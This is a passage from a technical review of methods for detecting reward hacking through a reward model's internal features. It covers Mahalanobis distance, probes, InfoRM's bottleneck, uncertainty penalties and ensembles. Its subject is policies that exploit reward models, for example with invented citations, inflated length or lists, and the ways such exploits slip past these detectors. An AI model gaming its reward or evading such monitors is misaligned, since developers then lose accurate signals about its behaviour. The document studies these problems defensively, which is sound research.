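the average displacement divided by the standard deviation of the reference set along the same direction. The division is necessary because training may shrink or stretch all the features, so raw lengths from two models aren't comparable.

Suppose a false citation moves the base model's features by 0.6 along a direction u, and ordinary responses have a standard deviation of 0.3 in that direction. Then s = 0.6/0.3 = 2. If the shift in the reward model is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.25, s = 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. If the features are Gaussian with equal spread for true and false citations, a random response with a false citation would lie farther along u than a random one with a true citation 92 percent of the time in the base model and 56 percent in the reward model.

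Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used pairs like these to find and correct biases in five reward models. For hedging, they compared a plain answer with the same answer preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". For length, they had a language model expand correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. They took the direction between the average features of the two versions and removed each response's component along it before computing the score. This reduced the bias against hedging in all five models, so their scores had depended on the direction found from the pairs. The correction lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark by at most 0.8 points.

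The two texts in each pair must differ in little besides the feature being tested. An expanded solution differs from the original in wording as well as length, and an invented author may have a rarer name than a real one. For citations, a developer could swap authors between well-known papers, so that every name and title appears equally often in the true and false versions. The base model must know the papers, or it can't represent the difference either. A second set of pairs, in which one true citation replaces another, shows how far the features move when only the wording changes.

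In thousands of dimensions, the average of n pairs' differences has some length even when the differences are unrelated, and that length shrinks only as 1/√n. The developer should therefore estimate the direction u from half of the pairs and measure the displacement along u in the other half.

A small s doesn't prove that the attribute is gone. If a false citation moves the features one way in medical answers and the opposite way in legal ones, the average is near zero even though each displacement is large. Comparing the typical length of the individual δᵢ with the typical length for the wording-only pairs would reveal this.

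The test also covers only attributes that somebody thought to vary. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) trained a reward model on 400,000 preferences and measured how far individual responses lay from the centres of several named preference dimensions. Some responses were far from every centre, and the paper does not establish how the model scored them.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained to recognize an attribute from a network's features. It can combine many weak signals, while the matched-pair test uses only the average displacement. *LUMOS* (2026) uses a typical method to predict whether an answer is correct. At every layer, it takes the hidden state at the text's last token, scales each feature to the same variance, and fits a logistic regression. It then picks the layer that performs best on development data. To check for lost features, a developer would train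 separate probes this way on the base model and the reward model. Reward training may have rotated the features, in which case a probe trained on the base model would fail on the reward model even if nothing were missing.

The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random response with the attribute above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With 100 test responses of each kind, a useless probe will usually score within about 0.08 of 0.5, so detecting small differences between models requires larger samples.

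With 4,096 features, a linear probe can almost always fit any labelling of up to 4,097 training examples, even a random one, so only its performance on new examples counts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) also keeps all the hidden states from one question in the same fold of the data, because states from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated. The two members of a matched pair also need to be in the same fold.

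*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) adds controls by comparing its probes with probes for shuffled and random targets, and with the rival explanation that the network represents only its next-token predictions. For one of its test processes, the two explanations are linearly equivalent, so no linear probe could tell them apart. A set of citation pairs would have the same problem if the false citations always had rarer names.

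A successful probe is stronger evidence than a failed one. By Fano's inequality, a probe that is right 80 percent of the time on a balanced set shows that the features contain at least 0.28 bit of information about the attribute. A failed probe sets no upper limit on this information, since the features may encode the attribute in a way that a linear classifier can't use. A small neural network might find such an encoding, but it can also learn to compute the attribute itself, so its success is weaker evidence of what the features represent.

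Some evidence comes from models before and after reward training. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from which developers often build reward models. A linear classifier was about 80 percent accurate on every layer at predicting whether the model's solutions to mathematics problems were correct. Fein and colleagues fitted classifiers to the final-layer features of their five reward models. The AUROC was between 0.84 and 1.00 for length and between 0.81 and 1.00 for hedging, so the features still encode both attributes after reward training.

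The result closest to the citations problem is less encouraging. Fein and colleagues tried to separate agreement with a user's correct claim from agreement with an incorrect one, a distinction that depends on truth, not wording. The AUROC was 0.49 to 0.61 in four models and 0.77 in the fifth. When they removed the agreement direction from the features, they couldn't reduce harmful agreement without also reducing helpful agreement or causing other problems. These figures are rough, since one classifier scored 0.38, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, when they refitted it after removing a direction. They also didn't run the same classifiers on the base models, so reward training may not be the cause of the low scores.

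No one seems to have published measurements of effective rank or probe accuracy in the same language model before and after it became a reward model. The 80 percent for Llama and the low figures for agreement can't substitute for this comparison, because the tasks and methods differ. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* compares features before and after training, but it starts from models that were already reward models. It is therefore unclear how much feature information reward training usually removes, though anyone with both sets of weights could measure it in a day or two.

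Together with the detector's own distance, the two probes allow a diagnosis for each attribute:

| Probe on base model | Probe on reward model | Distance separates the responses | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| succeeds | fails on every layer | no | lost in reward training, or no longer linearly encoded |
| fails | fails | no | never linearly encoded |
| succeeds | succeeds only on earlier layers | no | lost before the last layer |
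| succeeds | succeeds on the detector's layer | no | present but swamped by other variation |
| succeeds | succeeds on the detector's layer | yes | the detector works for this attribute |

If the attribute is lost, the developer needs features from an earlier layer or another network. If the features still encode the attribute but it has too little effect on the distance to be detected, they are adequate and the developer needs a different novelty score.

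### Lost features and swamped features

Swamping occurs when ordinary variation in many directions dilutes a deviation in one, and the effect can be severe. Suppose an attribute shifts the features by 3 standard deviations along one direction and changes nothing else. A linear classifier using that direction ranks a changed response above an ordinary one 98 percent of the time. Mahalanobis distance does so only about 65 percent of the time with 128 features and 53 percent with 4,096.

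Li and colleagues measured how much of a detector's error comes from each cause. They paired each of four networks trained on ImageNet with each of three sets of novel images, and for each pair they trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on features of both familiar and novel images. They attributed its errors on held-out images to indistinguishable features, and called this error irreducible for any method that uses those features. That claim is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might do better.

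To measure swamping, they gave Mahalanobis distance some of the same advantage. They found the main directions of variation in the familiar and novel features combined, and kept whichever number of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) gave the best result. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed almost all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle, so most of the avoidable error in those networks came from irrelevant directions rather than missing features.

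Larger networks had both problems. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, the oracle's error was more than 5 percent on the hardest set, whose novel images resemble ImageNet's own. The best of six standard detectors also performed consistently worse than the oracle as the networks grew.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found the same pattern in text, documents and images. Across 19 settings, a linear classifier trained with labels separated novel from familiar inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, but detectors without labels usually did worse. The gap was almost zero for easy cases and typically 0.02 to 0.10 for novel classes similar to the familiar ones. Many of these comparisons are imperfect because the linear classifier used a 77-number summary of how the network reacts to disturbances, while some of the detectors used the network's ordinary features. One comparison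 that used the ordinary features for both tested a text network that had never seen posts from a newsgroup about Mac hardware. The linear classifier separated those posts from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.57 for the better of two distance detectors.

For Gaussian features with a shared covariance, the performance of Mahalanobis distance depends on how many standard deviations the novel inputs lie from the familiar mean, not on their direction from it. A detector fitted only to familiar inputs cannot learn which direction matters. This applies to a reward model's features as much as to a classifier's, although neither paper tested reward models.

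Before blaming swamping, a developer should check whether the reference set already contains the attribute, which is a simpler possible cause. Balachandran found a document benchmark that treated memos as novel even though they were in both the training data and the reference set. The labelled classifier scored 1.00, while the detector under test scored 0.33, worse than guessing. Removing memos from both and retraining the network raised the detector's score to 0.91.

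Checking for lost features doesn't always require retraining. In 20 controlled cases with image classifiers, Balachandran removed a class from only the reference set. The better of Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance then scored 0.81 to 1.00, up from 0.25 to 0.78. If preference data already contain false citations, a detector that treats them as familiar is working correctly, and the remedy is to clean the reference set.

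When the attribute is swamped, the right change to the score depends on where the attribute lies. In four of Balachandran's settings, 86 to 94 percent of the difference between novel and familiar inputs lay in the tenth of directions with the most variance. Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to those directions, and shrinking it towards Euclidean distance improved the AUROC in most settings, by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues saw the same effect with an ImageNet network. The citations example is the opposite case, because the revealing feature has very little variance and more shrinkage hides it. A developer can tell which case applies by calculating how much of the squared length of δ̄, the average displacement across the matched pairs, falls in the high-variance directions.

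A score tuned this way may not work for other exploits. When Li and colleagues used only the 32 directions that best revealed one set of novel images, they detected that set better than with all the directions, but detected the other two sets worse.

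## Measuring distance in the reward model's own features

The strongest evidence that a reward model's own features can reveal exploits comes from a modified reward model called InfoRM. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained this model to compress each response into a short vector, and found that exploits lay far from ordinary responses in the compressed features. In October 2025, Miao and colleagues added the chi-squared test on Mahalanobis distance and a training penalty on the same distance. Both papers also report that outliers in the features of a standard reward model, the kind most developers have, did not reliably mark exploits.

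### Compressing a response

InfoRM adds a stage between the language model and the score. A linear layer turns the last hidden state into two vectors, a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), usually with 128 entries each. During training the features are a random draw,

s = μ(x) + σ(x)·ε,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise, and a small neural network computes the reward from s. The noise limits how much information s can carry. If two responses have means that differ by much less than σ, the network that computes the reward can hardly tell them apart.

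The training objective, called an information bottleneck, is to maximize

I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y).

X stands for the responses in a pair, S for their features and Y for the rater's choice. The first term rewards information in the features that predicts the choice. The second term, weighted by β, penalizes any other information they contain about the responses.

Neither term is practical to compute, so training minimizes the ordinary preference loss plus β times a KL divergence. For each response, this is the divergence between the distribution of s and a standard Gaussian, and a single feature contributes

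½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1).

A feature with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every response has no penalty and carries no information. A feature with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 has a penalty of 0.82 per response. Multiplied by β = 0.1, the value that worked best, the penalty for a pair of responses is 0.16, so the feature is worth keeping only if it lowers the preference loss by more than that. For comparison, a model that guesses has a preference loss of 0.69.

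The theorem on complete loss of domain information assumed the same trade-off, with full compression as an idealization. InfoRM is deliberately designed to compress its features. If compression causes feature collapse, exploits should be especially hard to detect in those features, yet the detector worked better there than in a standard reward model.

Compression does seem to improve the score itself. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each reward model matched the correct label. The first two columns of figures are averages over two test sets from the same source as the training data, and the last two are averages over four outside benchmarks.

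| Language model | Standard, familiar data | InfoRM, familiar data | Standard, outside data | InfoRM, outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 72.9 | 73.2 | 56.3 | 59.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 71.8 | 73.2 | 58.4 | 60.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.7 | 73.5 | 60.0 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.2 | 73.8 | 64.1 | 65.4 |

The two kinds of model performed about equally on familiar data. InfoRM was ahead in all 16 comparisons on outside data, by 0.4 to 6.2 points and by 2.0 on average. These figures come from only eight trained models and have no error bars, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

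Miao and colleagues' 2024 experiments with a gold reward model support the same conclusion. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to label pairs, flipped a quarter of the labels in one version of the data, and trained policies against reward models with 1.4 billion parameters. With the standard reward model, the gold reward eventually fell, and noisy labels made the fall worse, but with InfoRM it kept rising on both versions of the data. Policies trained against InfoRM on real preference data also wrote shorter answers, which suggests that compression had weakened the reward for length. However, a reward model that is harder to exploit isn't necessarily better at revealing exploits, so the detector needs separate evidence.

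### From distances to an outlier share

The 2024 detector, the Cluster Separation Index, looked for groups of unusual responses. It sorted the optimized policy's outputs into clusters, measured the Euclidean distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest output of the starting policy, and summed these distances, weighted by cluster size. For a policy trained against a standard reward model, the index jumped between training steps 600 and 700, when outliers appeared in InfoRM's features.

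The 2025 version works on single responses and has four steps:

1. Run outputs of the starting policy and of the optimized policy through InfoRM and extract their features.
2. Compute the squared Mahalanobis distance D² of each output of the optimized policy, with the starting policy's outputs as the reference set.
3. Convert each D² into a p-value with the chi-squared test.
4. Report the share of outputs with a p-value below 0.01.

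Miao and colleagues call this share the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability. With 128 features, an output counts as an outlier when D² exceeds about 168. Before optimization the two policies are identical, so the share should start near 1 percent if the Gaussian assumption holds. In their experiments, the share stayed low early in training and later rose sharply.

Such a share is useful even if the detector is mediocre on individual responses, because a developer only needs to notice the rise. Miao and colleagues used this signal to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B on two datasets. In GPT-4's comparisons of the answers, the resulting policy beat both a policy trained to the end against the standard reward model and one trained with a KL penalty. According to the 2024 paper, its earlier index lagged somewhat behind the onset of exploitation and required running the policy on test prompts.

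### Where the exploits lay

The 2025 study covers the four language models in the table above and prompts from 15 datasets, including general instructions, questions with false premises and requests that test safety. GPT-4 labelled the optimized policies' responses as exploits or normal responses. In the plots for every model and dataset, the labelled exploits form a separate group at large Mahalanobis distance, while the policy's other responses overlap with those of the starting policy. This consistency across 60 combinations is the main strength of the evidence. The main weakness is that the separation appears only in plots, without an AUROC or error rates, so a developer can't tell how many exploits a threshold would miss.

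Of the three distances Miao and colleagues compared, only Mahalanobis distance separated exploits from normal responses. With Euclidean distance, the two groups overlapped heavily. With cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors, all the responses fell near zero. This comparison covers only one model and one dataset, Llama2-7B on AlpacaFarm.

The result suggests that the exploits differ from familiar responses along directions in which familiar responses hardly vary. Suppose 28 of 128 features have a standard deviation of 1 in the reference set and the other 100 have a standard deviation of 0.05. A familiar response's squared Euclidean distance from the mean averages about 28, with a standard deviation of 7.5. Shifting an exploit by 0.5 along one of the low-variance features adds only 0.25 to this distance, far less than the standard deviation. The same shift adds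 (0.5/0.05)² = 100 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, raising it from about 128 to 228, above the threshold of 168.

The earlier index used Euclidean distance and still reacted to exploits, possibly because it measured from the centres of clusters. Averaging many similar responses cancels much of their individual variation and leaves the shift they share.

In a standard reward model's features, responses were more spread out than in InfoRM's, and some lay far from the rest even though GPT-4 had not labelled them as exploits. Miao and colleagues conclude that exploits reliably appear as outliers only in InfoRM's features, and that developers shouldn't apply the outlier share or the distance penalty to other reward models. If so, this work doesn't support the standard method of measuring Mahalanobis distance in the last layer of an ordinary reward model, and provides some evidence against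 it.

That evidence is weak, though, because it consists of scatter plots. Neither paper gives the distribution of Mahalanobis distances in the standard model's features, although the 2025 paper does so for InfoRM. Points that look scattered in two dimensions may still be separable in the full space, and the reverse can also happen.

### Penalizing distance during training

If exploits lie far away, a developer can also discourage the policy from going there. Miao and colleagues replace the reward with

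r(x) − γD(x),

where D is the Mahalanobis distance in InfoRM's features, not squared, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The best value they found was 0.1.

The penalty's effect depends on the size of the deviation. With 128 Gaussian features, a typical response has a distance of about √128 = 11.3. An exploit that is 10 standard deviations out in one direction and otherwise typical has a distance of √(127 + 100) = 15.1. At γ = 0.1, the extra distance lowers its reward by 0.38 points, so an exploit that gains a full point would still score higher than a typical response. The penalty mainly deters responses that are very far from typical or gain little reward.

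The distance penalty helped in practice. On harmlessness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with the penalty to one trained against InfoRM alone in 35 to 44 percent of comparisons and ranked it lower in 16 to 20 percent, depending on the language model. The gain was smaller on helpfulness prompts, with 26 to 32 percent wins and 19 to 28 percent losses. On helpfulness, the distance penalty did better against InfoRM with a KL penalty, winning 51 to 62 percent of comparisons and losing 13 to 17 percent.

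A KL penalty penalizes any change in word probabilities, while the distance penalty applies only to changes that affect the features. The policy can therefore rephrase its answers freely, but an exploit that leaves the features unchanged also adds no penalty.

The distance penalty also has a theoretical motivation. Suppose the reward is linear in fixed features, and the preference data confine its weights to a region around their best estimate ŵ. A cautious developer could give each response the lowest reward that any weights in the region allow. If the region is an ellipsoid shaped by the covariance Σ, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives that lowest reward as

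ŵ · h(x) − √B · √(h(x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h(x)),

where B sets the size of the region. Measuring from the reference mean instead of from zero turns the second term into a Mahalanobis distance.

The derivation treats the two responses in a pair as independent draws from the starting policy, but they answer the same prompt, and whatever they share cancels in the comparison. The data therefore constrain the weights less along directions such as topic than the covariance of single responses suggests. The derivation also assumes that the reward is linear in the features, which InfoRM's is not. A more fundamental problem is that the ellipsoid only describes uncertainty about the weights of features the model still has. A feature that training has removed has no weight, so even perfect caution based on this uncertainty would not cover it.

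Using the penalty also weakens the detector. Miao and colleagues report that the outlier share stays low throughout training with the penalty, and they count this as evidence of less exploitation. But the penalty trains the policy to keep that same distance small, so a low share is close to guaranteed. The win rates are better evidence, because the policy was not trained on GPT-4's judgements.

### Two readings of the result

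Miao and colleagues attribute their finding to the information the bottleneck removes. A standard reward model's features contain a lot of information unrelated to preference, so a response can be far from the others for reasons that have nothing to do with its quality. After the bottleneck removes this irrelevant variation, the remaining features describe what people prefer, and a response that departs from those preferences lies far from the others.

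The collapse argument draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. A feature that marks invented citations may be irrelevant in the training data, so nothing in training makes a bottleneck keep it, even if that feature is what identifies an exploit.

The training objective allows both. Its penalty is an average over the training responses. A feature such as topic varies across all of them, so recording it adds a lot to the penalty, and training removes it. This is the kind of ordinary variation that dominates a distance. A feature for invented citations would be near zero on almost every training response, so recording it would add almost nothing to the penalty. The penalty would do little to remove such a feature, but the preference loss doesn't preserve it either, so whether it survives depends on pretraining, the initial weights of the added layer and interference from other features.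 Compression should therefore reliably reduce ordinary variation, but its effect on a rare feature is hard to predict.

The failure in the standard reward model also looks more like clutter than collapse. Collapse should produce misses, where exploits sit among familiar responses, but the examples that Miao and colleagues highlight are false alarms, where GPT-4 considered distant responses normal. They describe the link between outliers and exploits in standard reward models as weak, which could include misses, but they give no count of either error.

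A simpler possible explanation is that InfoRM has fewer features. A deviation along one direction reaches the 1 percent threshold at about 6.4 standard deviations with 128 features, compared with nearly 15 with the 4,096 of a typical 7-billion-parameter model. A narrow layer with no penalty on information might bring much of the same benefit. In one of the 2024 checks, which fits this idea, Miao and colleagues compared InfoRM models with three widths and three values of β, the weight on the penalty, which they chose from 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Labelled exploits appeared as outliers in all of them. If a much weaker penalty works as well, strong compression may not be what makes exploits visible. Testing the same architecture with β set to zero would settle this.

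### What the labels can show

GPT-4 received a prompt and a response, and judged whether the response was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request, or strayed extensively from the question. In one published example, the response properly answers a question about the right soil for a cactus and wishes the reader luck, then continues with advice on moving succulents outdoors.

These faults are easy to notice, and raters have opinions about them. Features that record repetition or refusal help predict preferences, so training favors keeping them in the bottleneck. The experiments therefore test the detector on exploits that it should catch under either reading.

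An answer with invented citations has none of the three faults, so GPT-4 would probably have labelled it normal. If InfoRM's features didn't distinguish invented citations from real ones, the answer would also have had an ordinary distance. It would then have counted in the plots as a success for the detector, so this design can't reveal the misses that the collapse argument predicts.

The labels can also make a detector look worse than it is. Some responses that are distant in the standard reward model's features may be exploits of a kind that GPT-4 wasn't asked to look for. GPT-4 also didn't see the rewards, so it would have applied the label even to a needless refusal that scored low and gained the policy nothing.

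### Whose exploits, and whose features?

In many of the plots, the policy was trained against a standard reward model, and InfoRM was used only to measure the policy's responses. This holds for the 2024 checks on width and β, and for the plots in both papers that compare policies trained on different reward models. Such a policy learns to exploit the standard model's errors, and nothing in its training favours responses that look ordinary in InfoRM's features. This may be part of why the exploits are easy to see in those features. The captions of the 2025 paper's main distance plots don't state which reward model the policies were trained against.

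If the policy used to compare InfoRM with the standard reward model was trained against the standard model, the standard model was tested on exploits of its own errors, while InfoRM was tested on exploits of another model's errors. A second standard reward model, trained from a different random initialization, would be a useful control. If exploits also stood out in its features, InfoRM's advantage would come from using a model the policy wasn't trained against, not from the bottleneck.

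Some evidence does come from policies trained against InfoRM itself. With β below 0.1, the outlier share rose sharply late in training, so these policies drifted far away in the features. At β = 0.1, the rise disappeared on helpfulness prompts, but a mild drift remained on harmlessness prompts, where the policy's win rate also declined late in training. This overlap is the best sign that InfoRM's own features can reveal exploitation of InfoRM.

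However, the rise could have disappeared at β = 0.1 for two reasons. Stronger compression may have made the reward model harder to exploit, or it may have made the detector less sensitive, since changing β changes the features as well as the reward. GPT-4's win rates were also best at β = 0.1, which favours the first explanation, but only for faults that GPT-4 can recognize.

### Two extra steps in the pipeline

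Two footnotes in the 2025 paper describe processing that the four steps leave out. First, Miao and colleagues apply a "locality-preserving mapping" to the features, which they say makes exploits easier to distinguish as outliers. Mahalanobis distance doesn't change under any invertible linear map, so this step can affect the distances only if it is nonlinear or reduces the number of dimensions. In either case, some of the separation comes from the mapping and not from InfoRM's features. If the mapping was fitted to the optimized policy's outputs as well as the starting policy's, it also used information about the exploits that wouldn't be available when scoring a new response on its own. A fair comparison with a standard reward model would apply the same mapping to both.

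The second step keeps only samples inside a high-probability ellipsoid, so that the chi-squared test is roughly valid. Removing the most distant reference responses shrinks the covariance and makes every remaining distance larger. If the features are Gaussian, the effect is small. With 128 features and a filter that keeps the inner 95 percent of samples, about 1.4 percent of familiar responses would exceed a threshold meant to flag 1 percent. If the features have heavier tails, the filter discards unusual but legitimate responses, and similar ones will later raise false alarms. The low outlier share at the start of training suggests that this wasn't a serious problem in these experiments. Anyone who uses the method can check for this problem by computing the outlier share on fresh, unfiltered outputs of the starting policy.

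### Compression in other work

The two InfoRM papers come from largely the same team, so the second extends the first rather than independently replicating it. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* describes a later method inspired by the bottleneck, but it aims to remove biases such as a preference for longer responses rather than detect outliers.

Work on images offers some support for the bottleneck. *Exact Information Bottleneck with Invertible Neural Networks* reports classifiers that reliably detect novel inputs and are nearly as accurate as ordinary ones. This is weak evidence that discarding information helps, because these networks are unusual in two ways. Their inputs can be reconstructed from their outputs, and they learn how likely an image is within each class as well as which class it belongs to.

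Other evidence favours keeping more information. *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance Extended Information Bottleneck* (2023) extends the bottleneck objective to "nuisance" information, the part of an image that does not help predict its label, and trains the network partly as an autoencoder, which has to reconstruct its input. On a difficult novelty detection test, the AUROC rose to 87.2 percent from a previous best of 78.4. The method also changes the architecture and the training, so the retained information may not account for the whole gain. But the result shows that a bottleneck can detect novelty well without discarding everything irrelevant to the label.

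## Other warning signals computed from the same features

Besides distance, warning signals taken from reward models have included the reward itself, an estimate of how uncertain the last layer's weights are, the error of a second network that predicts the features, and disagreement among several reward models. Like distance, a signal that depends on a response only through the last-layer features h(x) can't make up for feature collapse. Doing so requires some other computation on the text.

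### The reward as a novelty score

Pikus, LeVine and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, an early study from the company Scale AI, borrowed the energy score from image classification. For a prompt with two responses whose rewards are r₀ and r₁, the score is

S = −log(e^(r₀) + e^(r₁)),

and a higher value counts as more novel. In a classifier, each output tends to be high when an input resembles the training examples of one class, so low outputs for every class suggest an unfamiliar input. The score needs only the rewards, which suits developers who can't read a model's internal activations.

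Pikus and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words in the inputs to a reward model for summaries. The model's accuracy fell, and it fell further when they changed the responses than when they changed the prompts. The energy score likewise detected changed responses better than changed prompts, and heavy changes better than light ones. When they changed the responses lightly, the model's accuracy dropped faster than its confidence, which left it overconfident. Under heavy changes its confidence dropped too, and matched its accuracy better than on the original text. Light changes are closer to the case that matters here, since an optimized policy usually writes fluent prose. The researchers don't claim that random words represent other kinds of novelty.

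The energy score has a more basic problem with exploits. It is computed from one reward per response, and for a single response it reduces to −r. It therefore flags low rewards, such as those of scrambled summaries, whereas exploits get high rewards. Two ordinary responses with rewards of 1 and 0 have an energy score S of −1.31. If an exploit with a reward of 4 replaces the first, S falls to −4.02, and the pair counts as more familiar than before. Reversing the sign would only give a threshold on the reward, which would also flag real improvements. The level of S is also arbitrary, because the preference loss determines only the differences between rewards.

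### Uncertainty about the last layer's weights

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use the whole feature vector. They estimate the uncertainty of a reward as

U(x) = b √(h(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ h(x)), with M = λI + Σᵢ hᵢhᵢᵀ.

The sum runs over every preferred and rejected response in the preference data. I is the identity matrix, λ is a small constant, and b sets how cautious the estimate is. As in the theory behind InfoRM's distance penalty, a reward is uncertain when the features point in a direction that the preference data cover poorly.

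This is close to a Mahalanobis distance. Let n be the number of responses in the sum, with mean μ and covariance Σ. The average of hᵢhᵢᵀ is Σ + μμᵀ, so

U² = (b²/n) · hᵀ (Σ + μμᵀ + (λ/n)I)⁻¹ h.

The factor b²/n doesn't affect which responses rank as more uncertain, and λ/n is shrinkage that weakens as the data grow. The rest of the formula is the squared Mahalanobis distance without centring, so it uses distance from zero instead of from μ and adds μμᵀ to the covariance. If a developer first subtracted μ from all the features, U would rank responses exactly as Mahalanobis distance with shrinkage does.

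Centring can greatly change the uncertainty estimate. Suppose one feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 in the reference set, ignoring shrinkage and the factor b²/n. A response with a value of 20 has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 100, but the uncentred formula gives 20²/(100 + 1) = 3.96, against an average of 1 for familiar responses. A response with a value of 0 is equally far from the mean, but the uncentred formula gives it 0, the lowest possible uncertainty. Detectors often pick up novel inputs because a familiar feature is missing, and here a missing feature would lower the uncertainty.

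Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the estimated reward differs from the true one by at most U plus a constant. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, among other conditions. U covers errors in the head's weights, while the constant covers errors in the features, including feature collapse. The researchers drop the constant when they compare responses, and the remaining term, U, doesn't account for features that training has removed. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) similarly argue that such methods account for the limited number of preference pairs but not for uncertainty in the features that pretraining supplies.

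In tests with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, U rose as the gap between the 7-billion-parameter reward model's score and the gold reward widened. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models, which together are about as large as the 7-billion-parameter model, tracked the gap less well, especially on summaries of Reddit posts, and using five models didn't help. This is useful evidence for monitoring a training run but weaker evidence about individual responses, because anything that grows as the policy drifts will correlate with a gap that also grows.

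Subtracting U from each response's reward gave policies that beat ordinary Proximal Policy Optimization in 50 percent of comparisons on 100 summarization prompts and lost 30 percent. On 200 dialogue prompts the result was 33.5 to 27 percent, a margin that chance could easily produce. The researchers' preferred method penalizes the policy as a whole by

b √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g),

where g is the difference between the average features of the policy's responses and those of a set of good answers. It won 75 to 18 percent on summaries. Much of that margin came from the good answers themselves, since it shrank to 55 to 39 percent against an ordinary policy that also used them. An exploit that leaves the average features where they were adds nothing to the penalty.

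### Predicting the features from the text

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's hidden state at one layer from a prompt and response. They train it only on ordinary responses, use its squared error on a new response as a measure of novelty, and subtract a multiple of that error from the reward. The method reverses a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for reaching states it can't yet predict.

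The predictor's error doesn't depend only on the reward model's features, because the predictor also processes the text. Two responses with identical target features can therefore still produce different errors. But if the target features never change when a citation is false, nothing trains the predictor to treat false citations in any particular way. A false citation might still change the error by accident, but a developer can't rely on that.

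The method worked well on the exploits that Yu and colleagues studied. A language model wrote up to 512 solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and a reward model chose among them. Accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent with 512 solutions. Subtracting the error raised accuracy with 512 solutions to 81.1 percent. In a separate comparison, a predictor trained to copy a randomly initialized network reached at most 74.9 percent with 512 solutions, so the reward model's features were much better targets than random ones. A larger predictor copied the features more closely but usually led to slightly worse choices, probably because it also predicted the features of unusual responses well.

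It is less clear whether the method detects exploits as such. On BigBench-Hard, a harder set of mostly different tasks, choosing the response with the lowest error and ignoring the reward gave 22.1 percent accuracy at 512 solutions. Using the reward alone gave 1.7 percent, and combining the two gave 11.0 percent. Picking the most typical response worked better than using a bad reward. In the exploit the paper prints, a long solution reaches the wrong number and leaves out the answer line the prompt required. Detectors tend to find missing familiar features like this one easily.

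### Disagreement among several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same task, and a large spread in their scores for a response serves as the warning. The cheapest version puts several heads on one shared network. If C is the covariance matrix of the heads' weights, the variance of their scores is

h(x)ᵀ C h(x).

This again depends only on h(x). If the weights vary as the preference data's coverage predicts, C is proportional to M⁻¹ and the variance is proportional to U². Giving each member some layers of its own can help. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which members with their own LoRA matrices (small trainable matrices added to the shared network) resisted exploitation better than members that differed only in their heads.

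Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much it matters whether ensemble members come from the same pretraining run. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. They then trained five reward models from each, using different seeds. At each size, the 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs. But when the researchers used one model to choose the best of several responses, the others disagreed about its choices. Models from a different pretraining run rated those choices clearly lower than models from the same run did, because models that share a pretrained network also share some of its errors.

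Ensembles of five reward models showed the same pattern. On summaries, with the largest reward models, the chosen response beat one from the starting policy 90 percent of the time when the ensemble members came from different pretraining runs, 87.3 percent when they differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 85.3 percent with a single model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may share some of their errors. Evaluation with a separate language model that hadn't trained on those preferences revealed more exploitation.

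Eisenstein and colleagues found that no ensemble eliminated reward hacking. Reinforcement learning exaggerated five patterns in the responses even when the ensemble's members came from different pretraining runs. In a dialogue task, about 8 percent of the responses in the preference data were lists, but the share rose to roughly half in the policy trained against the ensemble and in three of the policies trained against single members. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the original. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the opportunities for error. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

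Feature collapse can also make the members agree. They all learn from the same pairs, so they can all lose the same feature, and a difference in that feature then can't make their scores differ. Disagreement can also miss a difference in a feature that the members keep. If the feature never varied in the pairs, the members learn no weight for it, so its weight stays near its random starting value. With starting weights of about 0.02, a common choice, a feature value of 1 would spread the members' scores by only about 0.02 points. Mahalanobis distance in one member's features could easily detect that value if the feature hardly varied in the reference set.

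### Errors that every member shares

More recent work has made the limits of disagreement precise. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write each of J members' scores as the true quality plus an error. If all errors have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of the average score has variance

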